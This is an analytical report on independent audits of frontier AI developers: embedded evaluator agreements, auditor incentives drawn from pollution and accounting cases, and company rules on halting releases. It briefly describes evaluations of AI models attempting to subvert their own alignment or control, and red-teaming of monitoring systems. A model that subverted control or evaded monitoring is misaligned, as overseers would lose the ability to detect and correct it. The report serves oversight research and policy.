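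Anthropic had hosted a similar exercise earlier in the year, which one of its employees initiated. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, in March, reported several new vulnerabilities.

### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards a more controlled pace of development. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also embed independent evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

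Neither "employee-like" nor "employee-level" access has a settled meaning. Most employees can't read everything their company owns. In October, METR offered a sensible interpretation, quoted in Mother Jones, that an outside researcher should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions typically has. Under this interpretation, an evaluator who studies monitoring might not be entitled to see customer contracts, but she could look through the monitoring system without asking for each file.

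Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not influence decisions about development. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by a developer and publish the result.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had employee-level access, CNA reported. They had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

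This is the most generous arrangement of the year on paper, but it will take time to learn how it works in practice. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but both assess sections that Anthropic wrote. The grant would also let METR choose and investigate an incident that Anthropic had not written about.

### OpenAI's four agreements

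OpenAI announced its agreements with the four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro reported that OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Each evaluator has a different assignment.

Apollo has the most detailed one. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and look for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. They will examine four claims:

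- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR's assignment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the terms at length.

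Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests will last six weeks. Goodfire will monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour, using its tools for studying the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not designed to show the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

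The first table compares what evaluators could see under each arrangement. A dash marks a term that the accounts cited here do not give.

| Arrangement | People and duration | What they can examine | Whom they may speak to | Who sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February–March | —; one month | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring | — | METR, in a process it developed with the companies |
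| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two; three weeks | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | — |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six; — | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | — | METR assesses independently |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November | Six; four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI and Apollo agreed on four claims |
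| METR at OpenAI, announced November | —; — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — | METR, within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November | —; six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI and Transluce agreed on a review of alignment tests |
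| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November | —; — | Internal models and training runs | — | OpenAI and Goodfire agreed on monitoring and debugging |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training. With a series of them, evaluators can see when an unwanted behavior appeared and what OpenAI was rewarding at the time, which they can't learn from the finished model.

### Who controls the published findings

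The second table shows what evaluators could publish, and whether their assignment includes checking that the company follows its own safety framework.

| Arrangement | Who may redact | May the evaluator disclose redactions? | Is compliance with the framework in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Each company, for its own non-public information | Yes; METR did so only if it judged them highly relevant | No; the subject was rogue deployments |
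| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not independently | No; the subject was monitoring |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, in limited categories | — | Safety practices are in scope; the announcement does not name the framework |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions | No |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November | OpenAI, for confidential information | — | No |
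| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI; Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models | — | Not at first |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential information | — | No |

None of these arrangements is clearly a compliance review. The closest at OpenAI is a planned second assignment for Transluce, which would last about eight weeks in early 2027 and include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. That information might show an evaluator whether a bad result ever reached the person who approved a launch.

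Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will write two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency".

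Apollo is more restricted in publishing what it learns from conversations. It can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an authorised engineer told an Apollo researcher that her team had switched off a monitor for a week in October, Apollo could check the monitoring records and publish any gap it found. If the records were unclear, it could ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report the engineer's account as a finding.

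This rule is partly reasonable, since an engineer may be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every office rumour. But interviews are useful to an auditor largely because they bring up things that nobody wrote down, which Apollo will find hard to establish independently. The right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, because readers will wonder about the refusal, and that gives OpenAI a reason to confirm a statement that is embarrassing but true.

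### Trade secrets and the firing of three researchers

Companies fear, with some reason, that evaluators who work inside them could take proprietary information to rivals. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic and an assignment on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two companies compete directly. Even an evaluator who stole no files could cause damage by accidentally revealing, while advising one company, that another had tried a training method and abandoned it.

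Evaluators are also attractive targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Precautions like the on-site devices in the July pilot can reduce these risks without hiding much from the evaluator. Anthropic also has secrets to protect, but it accepted broad access and limited its redactions to named categories. This suggests a frontier developer can protect its secrets on terms considerably more open than OpenAI's, though Anthropic's terms may still cause problems.

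The handling of secrets is also central to a dispute about OpenAI's staff. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

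According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni gave a similar account. He said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In their open letter, the three researchers said that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang did not describe a similar conversation, but she warned that remaining staff would now fear losing their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

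OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI did not say what this was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. An earlier statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said that the three had mishandled information outside established procedures. OpenAI added that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

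The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The accounts may overlap, since someone could break an information policy while doing useful work with an evaluator. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence. But the effect on the remaining staff depends less on OpenAI's motive than on what they can learn from the case. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR was the problem has a reason to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators, without discussing the three researchers.

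### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In the same statement, OpenAI said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. When it announced the terms five weeks later, all three researchers it had fired said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Korbak calling the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week there. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

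Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assignments were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees tell an evaluator what the evaluation has missed. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

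OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Ahmad's description and most of the criticism can both be true. Unreleased checkpoints and monitoring records are sensitive, and few outsiders had seen such material before. But the terms don't amount to employee-like access in any ordinary sense. An OpenAI researcher who notices something odd can message whoever built the system and follow the problem into another team's work. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold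 information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Transluce said at the outset that the access for its assessment was not comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz thinks the terms clearly fall short of the pledge, but he is glad the work is happening and hopes OpenAI will use the pilot to move toward something better.

The first serious test came within three weeks, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly in early December that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the full scope of the assessment, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said evaluators had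 access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

The two men seem to agree that Apollo's access is centred on one reinforcement learning run, but they disagree about whether this is the starting point or the whole assignment. Apollo could learn a good deal from a single run about training incentives, the subject of its first report. But it couldn't learn from that run whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, one of the four claims that OpenAI published. If OpenAI widens the access for the second report, Meinke's complaint may turn out to be about timing. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it is, because neither side has publicly identified a particular request that OpenAI refused.

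Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo's access was insufficient for what it has to assess, and Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) described the same risk. That would be a disappointing result for four months of work by six people, but Apollo's terms would at least let it explain publicly which questions it couldn't answer and why.

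## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still be lenient, because in most industries the company she audits chooses her, pays her and can replace her the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An auditor hired this way knows she may lose the client if she reports problems, so she has a reason to lie even if nobody asks her to.

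### When honesty pays

Consider an auditor who cares only about money and has found that her client broke its own rules. She can report this, or she can issue a false pass. Honesty pays if

p × L > F

where p is the chance that somebody catches the false pass, L is what she would then lose, and F is the future fees, after costs, that an honest fail would cost her.

Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, pays its auditor $1 million a year for work that costs her $600,000. She expects to keep the client for five more years, for a total profit of $2 million, and thinks there is a 75% chance that Larkspur would drop her if she failed it. Her expected loss from failing Larkspur, F, is therefore $1.5 million. A false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost her $10 million in fines and lost clients, so her expected loss from a false pass, p × L, is $500,000. Because this is less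 than F, she passes Larkspur.

A regulator can change each of these terms. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of the audit without warning, raise p. If the regulator assigns auditors at random and Larkspur can't drop its auditor, F falls to zero. A fixed fee from a third party stops Larkspur from paying more for a good result. A generous fee also raises L, because the auditor has more to lose if the regulator bars her from future work.

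The table assumes that back-checkers repeat one audit in five and catch a false pass three times out of four.

| Arrangement | p | L | p × L | F | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur chooses and pays | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | A false pass |
| The same, with back-checks | 19% | $10 million | $1.9 million | $1.5 million | Honesty |
| Random assignment only | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | 0 | Honesty |
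| Random assignment, back-checks and a generous fixed fee | 19% | $12 million | $2.3 million | 0 | Honesty |

The margin matters because Larkspur could secretly offer her money. A bribe of slightly over $500,000 would buy a false pass with random assignment alone, but it would take more than $2.3 million with all three changes.

A generous fee can backfire if the company still chooses the auditor. If her annual profit from the client rises from $400,000 to $600,000, F grows to $2.25 million because the client is worth more to her. She would also lose up to $1 million more if somebody caught her, but a 5% chance of that adds at most $50,000 to p × L.

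This reasoning assumes that the auditor knows she is lying. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Penalties would do little to deter an auditor who believes her lenient report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on these remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required highly polluting plants there to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state regulator. On paper the safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a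 row.

Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and introduced four changes:

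- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

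Late in the second year, the college staff also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, but these back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system that share was about 80% lower, at roughly 5%.

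Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. So the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants.

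The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on the findings.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers introduced it for all the assigned auditors at once, so there was no randomised comparison. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no back-checks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency without random assignment.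 The old three-year limit had not removed that profit, because a lenient firm could move on to other plants.

Two years is also a short test, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The regulator found the results convincing enough to act. Its revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, set fees and rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, says it helped that industry, auditors and the regulator already agreed that the old system was failing.

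Back-checks would be harder to do in AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant the same way, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring a model's safety. Back-checks would work better on a company's records.

### Enron and the accounting board

In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it also audited. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Consulting work gives an auditor more to lose from honestly failing a client, because it can lose both the auditing and the consulting business.

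Andersen's clients left after the scandal, so its loss, L, was enormous, but the prospect of it had not kept the firm honest. Its partners may have thought they were very unlikely to be caught. A partner's incentives can also differ from the firm's. A partner whose career depends on one large client may lose more by upsetting that client than from her share of the damage from a scandal years later.

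The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which lowered F by restricting the other services that an auditor can sell to a company it audits. The act also raised p by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that inspects auditors and can fine them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

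The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection. Its best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026) reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that this share fell for the Big Four from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. For 2024, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected.

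The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so these rates overstate the problem in ordinary audits. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) noted in its latest report on Deloitte. Even so, inspection evidently did not solve the problem quickly, since two decades after Enron, inspectors found that about a quarter of the Big Four audits they selected lacked sufficient evidence.

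Part of the latest improvement may not be real. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), points out that the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, a drop that would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. If earlier trends had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings after the firms objected to them, but says this is speculation. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

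Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because the law keeps the firms' objections confidential. An inspector of AI auditors could lose credibility in the same way if the officials who chose its board and set its budget were friendly to AI companies.

### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor, as the policy analyst Keller Scholl recounts in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. A strict agency lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only about a decade later. Those penalties never threatened its survival, and the agencies had government certification throughout.

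Studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support part of this account. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

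In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree that clients would pay for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for a client to pay only for a favourable rating, but the client can still take its next bundle of mortgages to another agency.

### Who funds AI evaluators

AI evaluators generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on donations and cannot accept any made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

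The companies still give METR access to their models and free credits for using them. This support is large enough that an attacker who stole METR's key to public models used about $600,000 of one developer's free credits in three weeks. METR could probably replace such credits with donors' money, but no donor can give it access to an unreleased model. An unfavourable report could therefore put that access at risk, even though METR has no fees at stake. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to protect future access, and METR has acknowledged that its dependence on goodwill shaped its spring report.

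Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, which campaigns for audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, partly from employees of leading AI companies, as The Decoder reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage described these donors as insiders who want more accountability. That is plausible, but many experts at these companies also own shares in them. The conflict of interest would be more serious if AVERI audited the companies itself.

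Business partnerships can create a conflict of interest even if the company pays nothing for the audit. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture, for example, announced that they would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design products based on Claude models. If Accenture also audited Anthropic, an unfavourable finding could endanger the partnership, much as unfavourable findings could have endangered Andersen's consulting fees.

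### The shortage of qualified people

Strict independence rules are hard to apply because few people can do the work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. If auditors excluded everyone with shares in an AI company, they might have too few experts left. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should hold no direct stake in the company they audit, while other team members could disclose theirs. A recent employee of the company could work on a narrow technical question without leading the audit.

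Rules from financial auditing may not suit AI auditing either. They often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. An AI auditor whose clients paid equal fees, and who had no other income, would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven for the 15% limit. If each of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks hired one auditor, only one auditor could meet either limit, and the companies would have no other such auditor to switch to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

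Random assignment would be similarly difficult for AI audits because evaluators specialise. The 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment all made standard measurements, but a lottery among AI evaluators might send SecureBio's biologists to inspect a system that monitors coding agents. A regulator could instead assign a lead auditor at random and let her hire specialists, provided that the company had no say in whom she hired.

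### A market in private verification

Some reformers want the government to license private organisations to check AI companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, proposes that the government set the required safety outcomes and licensed verifiers check whether developers achieve them. Developers that chose to take part would gain partial protection from legal liability. A verifier could lose its licence if it failed to ensure the required outcomes. A similar proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, first published in 2023, would also let verifiers penalise developers.

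Supporters expect verifiers to compete by finding better ways to measure safety. Freedman also hopes to protect technical findings from political influence. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that society shouldn't rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

Scholl thinks that verifiers would compete to be fast and cheap, because a developer could choose whichever one required the least beyond the government's minimum. In some markets customers resist this. Someone buying a building, for example, wants a strict inspection because she doesn't want the building to burn down. But some buyers of AI may prefer light checks, since they would not bear all of the possible harm.

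He also doubts that penalties would be severe enough. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving the market with too few. They would have even more reason to hesitate in AI, which has fewer qualified firms.

Scholl's argument about incentives is hard to rebut while developers choose their own verifiers. Liability protection could make the problem worse, because companies would pay more for a certificate that shielded them from lawsuits.

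He is less convincing about random assignment, which he says would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. In Gujarat, auditors worked at randomly assigned plants and still earned more for accurate reports. AI verifiers could compete for a similar bonus or a larger share of future assignments. Somebody would have to measure the verifiers' accuracy, which is much easier when they check a company's records than when they predict a model's future behaviour.

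### Comparing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimated in 2025 that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. That would cover even the most demanding audits, based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund but an independent non-profit to administer it, which seems essential to the fund's independence because AI companies belong to the Forum.

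A regulator could instead appoint the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) agrees that public appointment reduces conflicts of interest but warns that it could cause delays and that private auditors may get less access than a public body would. Delays would be a serious problem because evaluators sometimes have only days before a release. Appointing an auditor to a company for several years would avoid a new selection before each launch and give the auditor time to learn the company's systems.

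Rotation limits how many years of fees an auditor can lose, but a false pass can still pay better for most of her term. In the Larkspur example, each remaining year adds $300,000 to F, so F falls below $500,000 only when she has at most one year left of a five-year term. Frequent rotation would strengthen her incentive to be honest but would waste much of what she had learned about the company.

An auditor paid by a fund may still go easy on a company that she hopes will hire her. A cooling-off period could require her to wait a year or two before joining a company she has audited. A similar wait for people moving the other way would keep a company's recent employees from auditing their former colleagues. Both rules would shrink an already small pool of auditors, at least at first.

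Brundage and colleagues also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They think insurers could be good clients for auditors, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover, and Koivula and Tlaie note that some AI risks are difficult to insure because of their global scale. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one way to pay auditors, though at their two highest assurance levels they would stop auditees from paying auditors directly.

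For AI, the most useful combination would probably be a multi-year appointment by a body outside the industry, a fixed fee, and a second team that rechecks a sample of release records. These measures still wouldn't remove the pressure on METR, which already takes no money from the companies but depends on them for access. To remove that pressure, an evaluator would need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw after an unfavourable report.

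## Who may halt a release under the companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their chief executives make or share the final decision to release a model. At each company, other people could intervene, but they have different powers and may learn of a problem at different times. Google DeepMind requires a corporate body to approve some releases, but outsiders can't tell which body makes the final decision.

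These rules change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

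OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments.

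The table compares three companies. A dash marks a point on which the sources cited here give no rule.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence? | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts, in a Risk Report every three to six months | The company, in a safety case |
| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers comment, but no body makes a formal recommendation | — |
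| Who decides? | The chief executive "or a person designated by them" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Who may overrule? | The board | The policy gives nobody an express power to reverse a release, but the board and Trust must approve some Risk Reports | Unclear |
| Does a threshold compel a halt? | Yes in the text, but leadership judges whether the conditions apply | Only in certain competitive situations | A safety case needs approval before general availability |
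| Are training and internal use covered? | Training at the Critical level; internal use in some cases | Some internal models, possibly after use has begun | The framework includes internal deployment |
| Who lets work resume? | No separate rule | No separate rule | — |
| What about outside audit? | Optional tests and expert opinions; regular security audits | A procedural review about once a year; outside review of some Risk Reports | Outsiders take part "where required or appropriate" |

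The entry on who decides at Google DeepMind comes from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary. The deciding body must give affirmative approval only for general availability, so a limited release to selected customers may not need it.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind gave three councils as examples of such a body, joining them with "and/or". This wording leaves unclear whether a team can take a safety case to another council after one rejects it, and whose view prevails if two councils disagree. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed much of the April 2026 update but called its new governance section "thin".

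Meta's earlier framework left release decisions to a leadership team without naming its members. Staff can't tell from such a rule whether one dissenting executive can stop a launch, or who decides if the team is split. In its earlier framework, xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for each main danger. An owner is easier to hold responsible than a team, but may have no power over a release.

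### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

Before a release that the framework covers, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for deeper testing.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

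OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a launch by itself. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This clause has a legitimate purpose, which is to prevent the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, but it also lets a launch go ahead while the group is still waiting for evidence it needs.

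If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate, the company's procedure allows the chief executive to review the recommendation, decide that the safeguards are sufficient, and launch on schedule. The company must keep a record of the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, within limits. OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for a major deployment, but it doesn't promise to disclose that the group disagreed.

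The group's members may find it hard to press an objection because the company's leadership appoints them and their chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI did not name the members in version 2. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the members also ran products whose launches they were reviewing.

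OpenAI has also changed who gathers the evidence. It dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could bring in more expertise, but may make it harder to tell who is responsible when a test is missing.

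### The board committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay releases, is above the chief executive. Version 2 gives it a more limited role, in which it can see how the process works, review decisions and require reports. The full board may reverse a decision "where necessary".

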